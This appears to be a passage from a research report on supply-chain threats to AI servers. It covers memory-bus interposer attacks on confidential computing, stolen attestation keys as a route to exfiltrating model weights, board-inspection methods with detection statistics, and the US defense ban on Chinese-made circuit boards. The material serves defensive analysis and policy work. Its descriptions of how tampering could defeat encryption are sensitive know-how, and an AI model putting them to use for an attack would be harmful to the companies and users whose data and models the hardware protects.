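None of the three companies disputed the results. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fixes for Battering RAM, and a month later said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's reason in both notices was that the attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the set of attacks it is designed to resist.

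Intel likewise said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in total cost of ownership. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls combined with protections such as TDX reduce the risk to GPUs.

Goodin objects that the makers do not display these exclusions prominently and that many companies tell customers something different. Nvidia itself had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic had written that such an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Goodin adds that some of these companies describe the limits correctly elsewhere.

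The exclusion makes sense for a company that runs its own guarded data center, but less sense for a customer who rents a server in a building they have never seen. It also leaves the risk from suppliers unaddressed, because guards who can stop a visitor carrying an interposer have no reason to stop a new server that arrives with one inside.

### How much of this a supplier could do

The interposer experiments show that someone with a running server and the right software access can defeat memory encryption. A supplier has neither once the server has shipped. TEE.fail requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and AMD describes Battering RAM as an attack for "privileged attackers". A supplier would therefore need an accomplice on the network or a second way in, such as the management controller.

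Without that control, a hidden listening device would miss most of the traffic. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one memory channel at a time, while Intel requires at least 16 channels for SGX and TDX. If a server spread its data evenly across 16 channels, the device would see about 6% of it. The researchers had to change the operating system to send the data they wanted through the channel being observed.

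A supplier would also have to make the device small enough to hide. The TEE.fail interposer sends its signals to separate recording instruments, which is possible on a workbench but not inside a memory module. Battering RAM is a better candidate because it is small and records nothing. SecurityWeek reports that it can stay inactive to avoid detection. But an attacker would still have to run software on the server to use it, then send the stolen data out through the owner's network.

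How easily an inspector could find the device depends on where it is. A technician who pulls out a memory module would see an interposer in the slot. A chip inside the module or between the layers of the main board would escape that check. However, its maker would have to keep it from disturbing DDR5 signals, which switch billions of times a second, in thousands of servers that nobody could adjust afterward.

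The most practical time to add an interposer is during final assembly, repair or shipping, when the memory modules are accessible. Moving final assembly out of China therefore helps more against this attack than against an altered copper trace. A bare board fabricator in Guangdong could in principle bury a device on the memory wires, but that would be much harder than any of the three experiments.

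BadRAM is closer to what a dishonest supplier could do. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, it changes only the stored information the server uses to determine a memory module's size. A module maker could write a false size at the factory without adding a part, and the module would look normal under an X-ray. But an attacker would still need control of the server's software to exploit the false size, and updated servers check for false sizes.

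An attacker can remove the interposer after using it to steal an attestation key, so later inspection of the server would find nothing. The attacker may not need the victim's server, because anyone can buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its key and use that key to make an unprotected machine look protected.

For an AI company, a stolen attestation key is a more plausible way to lose model weights than a listening device on the board. If the company rents servers from several cloud providers and sends its weights to any machine whose attestation report passes, an impostor with a stolen key could receive them directly, at full network speed. A company that runs models only on servers in its own building is less exposed, because it knows which processors it bought and can refuse reports from any others. An attacker who extracted a key from one of those processors before delivery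 might still pass that check.

The largest AI systems are less exposed than the servers in these experiments because an interposer on the main board can't reach the memory inside a GPU package. The CPU's memory is outside its package, so it is still a possible target. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own CPU, which none of the three experiments tested.

### Fixes and new attacks in 2026

No update will repair the processors already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. The researchers expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

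In the meantime, according to Goodin, the researchers suggest that programmers protect their most sensitive data by placing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of it, so that the ciphertext does not repeat. This would double the memory the data take up, which is acceptable for a few keys but would require a lot of extra memory for a model with a trillion weights.

Other proposals focus on the server's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data center. *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from an organization that vouches for the machine. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that users list the individual processors they trust, and they report that several blockchain services are adopting location checks, lists or both. These measures work well against an impostor with a server in a basement but do little against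 a supplier, because a server in the right building can still contain an altered part.

A more thorough remedy is to put cryptography in the memory as well. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes this for memory that can also do calculations. The processor and the memory would authenticate each other's messages and treat the wires between them as untrusted. Both chips would have to change, and the buyer would have to trust the memory's maker with keys.

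Chipmakers sometimes protect against attacks outside their threat models. Starting in December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different physical attack and described them as additional protection (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). It seems to have made this exception because it could fix the flaw in firmware.

Similar attacks are now possible without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *DisARMed*, extended the duplicate-address method to Arm processors and made it work from an ordinary program. *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*, from the University of Birmingham, describes a related attack on Windows PCs. As an interim measure, the university recommends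 a setting on some motherboards that stops software from rewriting the information stored on a memory module.

These methods give an attacker who can already run software on a server less reason to tamper with the hardware, although the owner can usually install an update against them.

### Failures that encryption can't prevent

Even perfect encryption only turns tampering into an error that the server can detect. This stops someone trying to steal data, but a saboteur may only want to cause an error. A broken trace, a shorted capacitor or a surge from a power module can disable a server whether or not it uses encryption.

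Stricter checks can make disruption easier. If a processor halts whenever a block of memory fails its check, a hostile part can stop the machine by corrupting a single bit. Designers can have the server retry or switch to a spare part instead, but a part that keeps causing errors will still take the server out of service. Owners have to manage that risk with spare machines, frequent saves of work in progress, and physical inspection of parts.

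## Inspecting boards for tampering

Inspectors have a good chance of finding an extra chip on the surface of a board, and can find one between the layers if they spend hours on each board. They are much less likely to find a control wire that is slightly too thin. Most methods compare the suspect board with a golden sample, a board trusted to be untampered, which helps little if every sample comes from the suspected factory. Researchers have reported perfect detection in small experiments on simple boards, but nobody seems to have published a detection rate for an AI server's main board.

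### Optical inspection

In automated optical inspection, a camera photographs the board, and software compares the picture with a reference board (a "golden sample") or with the design files. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to the 1960s and mentions one study that found modified fuel pump controller boards by comparing their photographs with those of normal boards.

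Cameras take seconds per image, while microscopes take minutes, according to the review by Mehta and colleagues. Inspectors can also project a pattern of light onto the board and measure the height of everything on it to within a few thousandths of a millimeter, which could expose a part with the right outline but the wrong thickness. However, surface images do not show the board's inner layers or the inside of a part, so a chip in a convincing resistor package could pass.

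Without a golden sample, the software has to recognize every part and judge whether it belongs there. Mehta's team tried to generate a parts list from photographs so that an inspector could check it against the official list. One early version found only capacitors, because the team had too few labeled pictures of other parts. Accuracy also fell considerably outside controlled conditions. Jessurun's team later published a larger training set, with more than 71,000 labeled items in 261 images. But the images show only 93 different boards, which is few for training image recognition software.

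### X-rays and tomography

A flat X-ray shows all of a board's layers on top of one another. That may be enough to spot a buried chip, but in a board with dozens of layers, the shadows of many wires overlap. In X-ray tomography, a computer combines pictures taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model. An inspector can then look at one layer at a time and compare its wiring with the design.

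Tomography is the most informative way to inspect a board without destroying it, but it is slow. Mehta and colleagues say that X-ray imaging takes hours per image and that the data for a single board can reach hundreds of gigabytes. The boundaries between dense and light materials also produce false marks in the 3D model, which could hide a small change or look like one.

Jessurun and colleagues write that X-ray methods proposed for bare boards don't work on assembled ones, because the mounted parts cause too many of these false marks. They are probably right about tracing a whole board's wiring, but they are too pessimistic about checking single parts, as River Loop showed by X-raying an inductor on a Supermicro board.

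Mehta and colleagues suggest adding materials that hide a board's wiring from X-rays, so that an attacker can't study the design. This would make inspection harder, because buyers would lose the best means of checking the inner layers. It also wouldn't hide the design from the fabricator, which would have it anyway.

Heat cameras can also reveal a part that draws power when it should not, and sound waves can reveal cracks and separated layers. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, pass through plastic packages but not through metal, so the broad copper sheets in a server board would block them.

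### Electrical tests

The fabricator's electrical test checks a bare board's connections against a list. It cannot detect parts that someone adds later, during assembly, but Mehta and colleagues overstate this limit when they say the test cannot detect Trojans. If the buyer repeats the test with a list made from its own design files, it should find any solid connection that the fabricator added. The repeated test would still miss a trace that conducts but is too narrow.

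Assembly plants can run three further tests on populated boards. For in-circuit testing, they press the board against a bed of spring-loaded pins and measure resistance and capacitance at thousands of points. Boundary scan uses test circuits inside the chips to check the wires between those chips. In functional testing, the plant gives the board realistic inputs and checks its outputs.

An added circuit can pass all three tests if it stays inactive and does not disturb any point the plant measures. The tests' designers wanted to find bad solder and missing parts, so they had no reason to look for a circuit that turns on only after a secret signal.

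### Measuring the power network

Nearly every chip on a board draws current from the same network of copper sheets, regulators and capacitors. Researchers can check this network by sending in weak signals at many frequencies and measuring how much comes back, which gives the network's impedance at each frequency.

If S is the reflected signal divided by the signal sent in, and Z₀ is the impedance of the measuring cable, then the network's impedance is

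Z = Z₀ (1 + S) / (1 − S)

An added chip changes the impedance, Z, even when it is switched off, because its pins and package have some capacitance and inductance. In the simplest model, the network resonates at a frequency of 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is inductance and C is capacitance. Extra capacitance lowers this frequency, and an inspector can look for the shift. But adding a 0.9-nanofarad implant to a 90-microfarad network would lower it by only about five parts in a million. Small implants are therefore easier to detect at high frequencies, where the board's large capacitors no longer dominate the impedance.

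The most extensive published test of this idea is by Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*. They measured the impedance at several points on an unpowered board, using a standard laboratory instrument and probes that cost about $20 each. Software then calculated how far the board's impedance curves were from those of genuine boards, and the board failed if the distance was well outside the normal variation among genuine boards.

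| Board | Number tested | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom two-layer board | 4 | Added circuits, including a small processor and a resistor | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due hobby board | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three added circuits | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All detected, no false alarms |
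| PYNQ-Z2 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single pass mark |
| MSI PC motherboard | 4 and 3 from two production lines | One transistor | All distinguished |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 fake | Cheaper parts | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno hobby board | 13 genuine, 26 from other makers | Different parts, same layout | All detected, no false alarms |

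These results are impressive, but the samples are small. A method that missed 45% of altered boards would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. The false alarm rate could also be as high as about 20%, even though all 13 genuine Arduino Unos passed.

The PC motherboard, with six layers and hundreds of parts, is the closest of the seven to a server board. Zhu's team bought unaltered boards from two legitimate production lines, treated one line as counterfeit, and traced the difference to a single transistor. The test shows that the method can detect one changed part on a fairly large board, but also that it can flag a board because of an ordinary change of supplier.

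The PYNQ-Z2 boards had a similar problem. Two genuine boards with chips from different production batches differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting reference measurements from every legitimate batch. A company with many suppliers would have to keep those measurements up to date.

An attacker could also hide an implant beside the board's own capacitors. In a simulation with six capacitors, measurements from a single point were hardly better than chance at detecting the implant, unless the point was right beside it. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked much better, but accuracy fell again with twice as many capacitors. AI processors need a great many capacitors to keep their power supply very steady, so their boards are probably among the hardest to check this way.

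Measuring at more points improves accuracy. On the Arduino Due, accuracy ranged from 62% to 91% with one point, depending on its location, and reached 100% with four. But checking each point alone and every pair of points takes n(n + 1)/2 measurements for n points, so five points need 15 measurements and fifty would need 1,275.

Zhu's team left out changes to signal wiring, which they expect functional tests to catch, so their method is best at finding added or swapped parts. It would probably miss a narrowed trace on a slow control line, because the line has no direct connection to the power network, and the altered board may still pass a functional test.

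### Sensors inside the machine

A group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts developed a similar method, ScatterVerif, which works directly with the reflected signal. In 2023 the group applied it to single chips and reported in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* that a portable instrument could distinguish aged chips from new ones without running any software on them.

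In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) built the instrument into the machine by programming a chip on commercial development boards to measure its own power supply. According to the abstract posted by the cryptology association IACR (2022), the chip could detect several kinds of tampering, including a slightly polished package and a probe held nearby. *ChipletQuake* (2025) extends this kind of sensing to packages with several pieces of silicon.

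A built-in sensor can keep checking a server after delivery without anyone taking the machine apart. It compares later readings with its first, so if the board already has an implant when the owner takes the first reading, the sensor will treat the implant as normal.

The same is true of radio-based detection, in which antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel within it. Inserting an object or moving a part changes the pattern. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) develops this technique and cites earlier work that showed it was feasible in a running 19-inch server. That earlier work is one of the few tamper detection experiments on server hardware, but it concerned interference with a finished machine, so the technique would be more useful against interdiction than against a fabricator that altered the board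 before it left the factory.

### When every sample comes from the suspect

A comparison can show that two boards differ but not which one is right. If a fabricator alters every board of a model, including the samples, every comparison method will show a match, as with the pagers in Lebanon.

Buyers have several ways around this, each with a weakness. For example, they can ask a second fabricator to build some boards from the same files. But the two factories will use slightly different materials and processes, as the two motherboard lines did, and those normal differences could hide a small change or cause false alarms.

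Buyers can also take one board apart layer by layer and compare it with the design. If it matches, the remaining boards from the batch can serve as references, provided impedance or X-ray measurements show that they are the same as the destroyed board. Zhu and colleagues suggest reverse engineering as a source of these references, called golden samples. The process is slow and expensive, but a buyer needs to do it only occasionally.

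In *Parasitic Circus*, Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to replace the golden sample with a computer simulation based on the board's design files. They compared the simulation with measurements of the real board and scored each comparison by the distance between the simulated and measured curves. To imitate tampering, they added capacitors in stages to one of the board's three power networks.

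For a design with five capacitors, a correct board scored 21 and one with two extra capacitors scored 60. For a design with seven, a correct board scored 170 and one with two missing scored 715. The method distinguished the correct board from the altered one in both cases, but each design needed a different pass mark. A pass mark of 200 would have worked for the seven-capacitor design, but it would have passed the five-capacitor board with two extra capacitors. An inspector might need to measure a genuine board to choose the right mark, which the method was meant to avoid.

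Saadat Safa and colleagues tested a single board design and give no detection or false alarm rates. Even with no parts mounted, the real board's resonance differed from the simulated board's by 17 megahertz, which they attribute to impurities in the board material. They had no counterfeit parts, so they imitated them by changing values in the simulation. They leave larger systems with hundreds of components to future work. The experiment justifies further work on simulation, but not yet relying on it to inspect a server board.

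Manufacturers are moving toward digital references to prepare new products for inspection faster. An inspection system normally needs a physical prototype to establish what a new product should look like. Evertiq's *Siemens partners with Nvidia to advance AI-powered PCB inspection* (2026) describes a plan to do more of this preparation virtually. A reference based on design files would also not depend on the first boards from a suspected factory.

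The design files themselves must be correct, and a fabricator such as Victory Giant may have helped write them. If the fabricator's engineers made a change at that stage, only a designer who knows why each wire is there could find it.

Some researchers are trying to detect tampering without a trusted chip for comparison. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that records a chip's electromagnetic emissions and uses software to look for unusual patterns. The method applies to single chips, and a Trojan that stayed dormant throughout the test would presumably leave no pattern to find.

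### Nvidia's inspections

Nvidia inspects all of its circuit boards with X-rays and AI image recognition, according to CNBC's *U.S. Confronts The Hidden Risk Of Chinese Circuit Boards* (2026). CNBC presents this as a precaution against anything that China or another country might have added. Nvidia does not appear to have publicly confirmed this or said who carries out the inspections, at which factory, or how much tampering they would catch.

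Nvidia's published material on inspection is about manufacturing defects. Nvidia (2026) says its software improved defect detection by 5% to 20% at Wistron's Fort Worth factory. If that is a relative improvement, a system that once found 80 of every 100 defects would now find 84 to 96. Nvidia also says that Pegatron and Inventec train inspection software on artificial images of defects, and that Inventec's version improved anomaly detection by about 10% in a test on the outer appearance of notebook computers.

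Software trained to recognize scratches and bad solder may overlook a neatly soldered chip. Software that flags any difference from a normal board would do better, but it has to ignore harmless variation. Instrumental's *NVIDIA Case Study* says that each server tray looks slightly different and that new faults often appear in the middle of production. It adds that most manufacturers still rely heavily on people to inspect trays. Instrumental sells inspection software, so it has an interest in making existing methods look inadequate.

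CNBC's claim is plausible if it refers to photographs and flat X-rays, which are quick enough for a production line, but much less plausible if it refers to tomography. If a plant made 20,000 boards a month and each scan took two hours, scanning them all would take 40,000 hours of machine time, or about 56 machines running day and night. Nvidia's inspections are therefore likely to catch an added chip on the surface and perhaps a buried one, but there is no public evidence that they would catch altered wiring on an inner layer.

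### How many boards to check

A buyer who can't examine every board thoroughly can examine a random sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of the boards and an inspector checks n of them perfectly. Each board has a probability of 1 − f of being normal, so the chance that the inspector finds at least one altered board is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the inspection detects only a fraction d of the altered boards it examines, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. The table gives the results for a sample of 300.

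| Boards altered | Perfect inspection | Inspection that finds half | Inspection that finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

To have a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects one board in a thousand, an inspector would need to check about 3,000 boards with a method that never misses it, or about 6,000 with a method that catches half of the tampered boards. A plant the size of the one in Fort Worth could check that many with cameras, but using tomography would be very expensive.

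Sampling is more likely to catch tampering the longer it continues. An inspector who checked 300 boards every month for a year would have a 97% chance of finding at least one altered board, even if only one in a thousand was altered. But if the plant shipped 20,000 boards a month, about 240 altered boards would have left it by the end of that year. Sampling is therefore better at deterring an attacker who fears exposure than at keeping altered boards out of data centers.

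False alarms limit how much inspectors can do. Suppose a quick test finds 90% of altered boards but also fails 1% of normal ones. If a plant tests 20,000 boards and 20 of them are altered, the test will flag 18 of those and about 200 normal boards, and someone must examine them all more closely. If most turn out to be harmless month after month, the staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. Zhu and colleagues had a small example of this difficulty when one of their five altered boards gave a reading quite unlike the other four and they could not see why.

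Random sampling is unlikely to catch targeted tampering because so few boards are altered. If an attacker alters one board out of 20,000 and makes sure it reaches the right company, a random sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including it. If that company bought 200 of the boards, it would have to inspect 190 of them for a 95% chance of including the altered one. A company that fears a targeted attack therefore has to check every machine it uses for its most sensitive work.

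A board fabricator usually can't target a buyer as precisely as someone who intercepts a delivery, so sampling is more useful against fabricators. The sample has to be random. If the fabricator chooses the boards for inspection, or knows which serial numbers the inspector will pick, it can make sure those boards are clean.

Buyers can also inspect a few boards very thoroughly and take a quick measurement of every board. Taking apart a single board could reveal a change made to all of them, while boards altered in only a few cases should stand out in the quick measurement. The fabricator therefore risks detection however many boards it alters, unless the changes are too small for either method to detect.

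### Bare boards and populated boards

A board is easiest to inspect before parts are mounted on it. Both faces are visible, a probe can reach every contact, and no metal-filled components obscure the X-ray image. The buyer can also afford to cut some boards open, since they do not yet carry expensive GPUs. But an inspection at this stage can't catch anything added during assembly.

| Method | Bare board | Populated board, before its cold plate | Finished tray |
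|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outer wiring | Added, missing or swapped parts | Little, unless someone takes it apart |
| X-ray | Inner wiring and buried parts | The inside of single parts, with wiring harder to read | Little, because metal is in the way |
| Electrical test | Every connection, if the list is independent | The points the test covers and how the board works | How the machine works |
| Power network | Possibly changes in the layers or board material | Added or swapped parts | Readings from built-in sensors |
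| Taking a sample apart | Relatively cheap | Very expensive with GPUs mounted | Most expensive |

The best place to check Chinese-made AI server boards thoroughly is the receiving dock of the plant in Taiwan, Mexico or Texas that will mount the parts. By then the fabricator no longer controls the boards, so its staff can't choose the sample or edit the test list. Rejecting a board also costs the least at this point. If the plant finds the same change in several boards, it can stop the whole batch before any of it reaches a customer.

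The plant can check small parts at the same stage by X-raying a few from each reel. Programmable chips are harder to check because an X-ray doesn't show their code. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a paper with funding from the US Defense Department, says that companies have no practical way to screen incoming chips at the speed they need. It proposes measuring the power that small processors draw and using a statistical model to flag unusual ones.

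Inspectors can next check the board after the plant has mounted the parts and before it attaches the cold plate. They can compare photographs of the board with the parts list and X-ray any suspicious resistor to see whether it contains a chip. They could also measure the board's impedance and send the measurements with it. Whoever builds the tray could repeat the measurements on arrival to find out whether someone had added a part on the way. Both sets of measurements would come from the same board, so ordinary differences between boards would not cause false alarms.

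Replacing a chip with an identical one might not show up in these measurements. When Zhu's team removed the main chips from their PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back on, the boards' scores changed by at most about 11, far below the threshold of 100. Legitimate repairs are therefore unlikely to make a board fail, but an attacker could also remove a memory chip, change its contents and put it back. The server's firmware checks would have to detect the changed contents.

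## The US ban on Chinese-made circuit boards in defense systems

A US law bars the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) from buying certain circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea starting January 1, 2027. The department plans to judge each board by where the bare board was made, which is often still China even after server assembly moves elsewhere. But the law covers only sensitive military systems, so it will not affect most AI servers, which private companies buy.

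### A start date without a final rule

Congress first passed the ban in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, to start on January 1, 2023, according to Wifcon's *Additional Requirements Pertaining to Printed Circuit Boards*. The act for fiscal year 2022 postponed the start by four years and changed how the ban treats commercial products, which are goods of a kind that private customers also buy. The original ban excluded these products, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026). The amended ban can cover them unless the department writes a rule to exempt them.

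The current text of the ban, in the U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards*, covers boards in commercial products only when they are in sensitive systems. Crowell's description of the amended ban as covering "almost all" such boards is too broad.

The ban also applies only to contracts that the department signs after it issues a final rule. On July 2, 2026, the department published an advance notice, which asks for comments before officials draft a proposed rule. A final rule by January would be extremely fast, so the ban will probably not cover any contracts on the day it takes effect.

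### Which boards count

The ban covers a board only if it belongs to a "specified type" and has a sensitive use. The specified type is a board in an electronic device that routes, connects, transmits or secures data and commonly connects to a network. A server's main board clearly qualifies as this type. The department can add other kinds of product only after issuing final regulations with at least 12 months for comment, whereas the July notice allowed two months.

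The law recognizes three sensitive uses:

- The board performs a mission-critical function in a product that is not commercial.
- The board is part of a "defense security system". This is an information system that the department, or someone acting for it, uses for command and control, as an integral part of a weapon, or for work critical to military missions. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll and personnel, do not count as critical to missions.
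- The board is part of another system that stores or transmits information, and the contract identifies that system as "national security sensitive".

Law firms summarize these definitions differently. Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026) omits the "national security sensitive" category, while Crowell includes it. The department can use this category to bring an ordinary commercial server under the ban by naming the system in the contract.

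Wiley also writes that the board itself must handle data and commonly connect to a network. The statute's wording more naturally applies those requirements to the device that contains the board. If so, the small boards in a server's front panel and power modules are covered too, though a board that only supplies power might not be under Wiley's reading.

### Where the factory is

The statute forbids buying a board "from a covered nation" but does not define "from". According to the extract in EMSNow's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs*, the notice refers to companies "located in or controlled by" one of the four countries, but the department will focus on "the geographic point of fabrication" for bare and partially manufactured boards.

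This approach is a better guide to tampering risk than the country of origin on a customs form, because a bare board from Guangdong would still count as Chinese after a plant in Taiwan mounted chips on it. It should also cover boards that a Chinese factory laminates and an American company finishes.

It is less clear how the department will treat ownership. A test based on location would exclude boards from TTM's plants in Guangdong, even though TTM is an American company. It would allow boards from Victory Giant's plant in Thailand, even if the company keeps its design files and test programs in China. The words "controlled by" might exclude the Thai plant, or might apply only to companies that a government controls.

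The law excludes boards from only four countries, although some press accounts have described it as a requirement to buy American-made boards. A contractor can buy boards from Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, and American fabricators will have to compete with suppliers there for any orders that leave China.

### A weapons program, a military office and an AI laboratory

Suppose a radar program for a missile defense system orders 40 servers. A factory in Huizhou, Guangdong, made their bare main boards, and a plant in Taiwan mounted the chips. The servers are an integral part of a weapon system, so the boards fall under the ban even if the same model is sold to the public. The contractor has to find out from the Taiwanese plant where each bare board was made, then either get servers with boards from another country or ask for a waiver.

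The statute's one other exception is for commercial products, even in a defense security system. The department may grant it if the contractor meets the department's supply chain security standards and either agrees to specific steps to protect the product from tampering or satisfies the department that it has a good enough method of tracing components. Crowell expects the department to use this exception but says its limits will depend on individual contracts.

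Now suppose a military payroll office buys 40 of the same servers. They are commercial products for routine administration, so the ban does not apply unless the contract designates the system as national security sensitive. The boards could come from the same Huizhou factory, or even the same production panel, as the ones the radar program had to reject.

Redstone GCI, a consultancy for government contractors, expects the ban to cover a computer monitor in a major weapon system but not the same monitor in an unclassified office (*DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR*, 2026). The weapon example is less certain than Redstone suggests, because a monitor may not count as a device that commonly connects to a network.

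The law limits only what the Defense Department acquires, so it does not stop a private AI laboratory from buying the same servers. Most AI servers therefore fall outside it, whatever the department decides about commercial products. A laboratory could write similar conditions into its purchase contracts, but it would have to pay for the tracing and testing itself.

The law could still affect a laboratory that sells services to the military. If the laboratory runs a model for command and control on its own servers, those servers may be part of a defense security system, because the definition includes systems that another organization operates for the department. The laboratory might then keep a separate group of servers for military work and buy its other servers as before. An intruder looking for the model's weights could search either group.

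The number of commercial servers in this middle ground is hard to estimate. According to Redstone, the notice asks technology companies what percentage of their sales to the department would count as defense security systems. MeriTalk reports that the department says its approach is not a blanket ban on commercial products, and that it wants strict requirements only where a compromise could directly threaten missions, troops or national security. The same commercial server could meet that description if used for military planning but would not if used for personnel records.

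### Conditions for a waiver

The statute lets the secretary of defense waive the ban if doing so supports national security and raises no significant concerns about counterfeiting, quality or unauthorized access. The secretary must also find that adequate boards are not available elsewhere at a reasonable cost. When judging cost, the secretary must ignore prices in non-market economies, so a contractor could not get a waiver just by showing that a Chinese board is cheaper. The department has ten days to explain each waiver to the armed services committees of Congress.

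The July notice proposes four further conditions, which Wiley sets out:

| Condition | What the contractor must provide | Main weakness against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier certification, ISO/IEC 20243 | A current certificate for practices that guard against tampered and counterfeit products | It covers a company's procedures, not a particular board |
| Manufacturing traceability, IPC-1782 | Machine-level records of the materials and fabrication equipment | Some of the records come from the factory under suspicion |
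| Independent testing, IPC-1791 | Tests by a trusted assembler in the US or an approved allied country, or by a department laboratory | Tests can miss small changes to inner wiring |
| Protection of design data | Safeguards for all unclassified digital design files | The fabricator still needs the files that describe the copper |

The department does not want to accept a supplier's assurances because factories in the four countries "cannot legally or practically guarantee" the protection of controlled unclassified information. This is government information that is not secret but still requires safeguards. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for example, requires organizations to support state intelligence work, so a factory's managers might sincerely promise to protect a design and be unable to do so.

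But if no factory in China can protect design data, a contractor can't meet the waiver's condition on that data and still have the board made there, because the factory needs the layout. The department seems aware of this problem, because it asks how contractors could protect design data when they send manufacturing requirements to a factory in a covered nation. Contractors could withhold the schematic, the firmware and the board's intended use, but a skilled engineer could still learn a good deal from the copper pattern.

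Independent testing is the only condition that requires anyone to examine the finished board. The trusted assembler must test the board before a contractor installs it in a larger system. If the assembler has financial ties to the contractor, a department laboratory must also validate the results. This precaution is sensible because a contractor waiting for parts has a reason to want a favorable report.

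Redstone says the waiver application must also include a plan to ensure that the board contains no unauthorized logic, malicious alterations or counterfeit parts. A plan can realistically rule out an added chip but not a slightly narrowed control wire on an inner layer, so the department will have to accept some risk or refuse the waiver.

Traceability records would be most useful after someone found an altered board. Investigators could look up which machines made it, which other boards went through those machines and which systems received those boards. Contractors would have to keep the records and inspection images for ten years after the final delivery or for the life of the system, whichever is longer. They also could not cite trade secrets to delay an official's request for the records.

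The obligations would pass to subcontractors at every tier, including those that supply commercial products. The prime contractor would have to collect certificates and manufacturing records from companies it may never have dealt with. This is somewhat at odds with the statute, under which the department must avoid certification requirements for commercial products as far as practicable.

Waivers will probably be rare. According to Crowell, an application must include not only the certificates and test reports but also evidence that no other supplier is available and a plan for switching to one. Renshaw (2026) reported in *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* that a separate order in July 2026 made it harder for defense contractors to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers. The order's effect on circuit boards is unclear, but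 it shows that the government wants fewer exceptions.

### The dispute over timing

The department estimates that IPC-1791 certification takes 8 to 16 months and that the other two standards take 3 to 11 months. A company that started on the day of the notice would therefore get IPC-1791 certification between March and November 2027. In the notice, the department asks whether a phase-in period of 12, 18 or 24 months would be reasonable.

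In comments submitted in August, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, asked for a longer delay of 36 months between the final rule and the date the requirements apply to commercial products. If the department issued the rule at the end of 2027, those products would have until the end of 2030. The Chinese commentary *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (王润莲, 2026) reports ITI's comments and the response from American board makers.

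ITI argues that commercial manufacturers do not normally build separate production lines for government customers. If a whole line has to meet defense standards, private customers share the cost of certification and tracing. If the manufacturer builds a second line for the military, it pays for equipment that may often stand idle. ITI also objects to replacing a general exemption for qualifying commercial products with separate waiver applications.

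ITI's members would bear many of these costs, so it has an interest in delay. But the argument about production lines is sound. The military is a small customer for servers, and manufacturers may prefer losing its orders to redesigning a supply chain that serves much larger buyers.

In a statement on September 11, the Printed Circuit Board Association of America said it wants the department to exclude Chinese boards without further delay. In I-Connect007's *American Made Advocacy* (2026), a column published before the comment deadline, the association says that American industry is "ready to get China out of our supply chains". Its members would gain orders from a strict rule, but their complaint about delay is reasonable, because a company that invests in new capacity needs to know when customers will have to change suppliers.

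As investors in China reacted to the dispute on October 12, shares in the laminate maker Goldenmax fell by the daily limit for a second day, and several other suppliers' shares also dropped sharply. Analysts at Citi estimated that the ban would directly affect less than 1% of demand for Chinese circuit boards. They put the world market for aerospace and defense boards at about $1.4 billion.

Citi's market figure may be too low. The American board makers' association estimates that defense accounts for about 40% of domestic demand for boards. American plants make about 4% of the world's boards, so if the association means 40% of those plants' output, their defense sales come to roughly $1.4 billion. That would match Citi's figure for the whole world, leaving nothing for Europe or Asia. But even if the true market were twice Citi's figure, it would be only about 3% of world circuit board sales,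 so the estimate of a small effect on China is credible.

### Separate limits on Chinese chips

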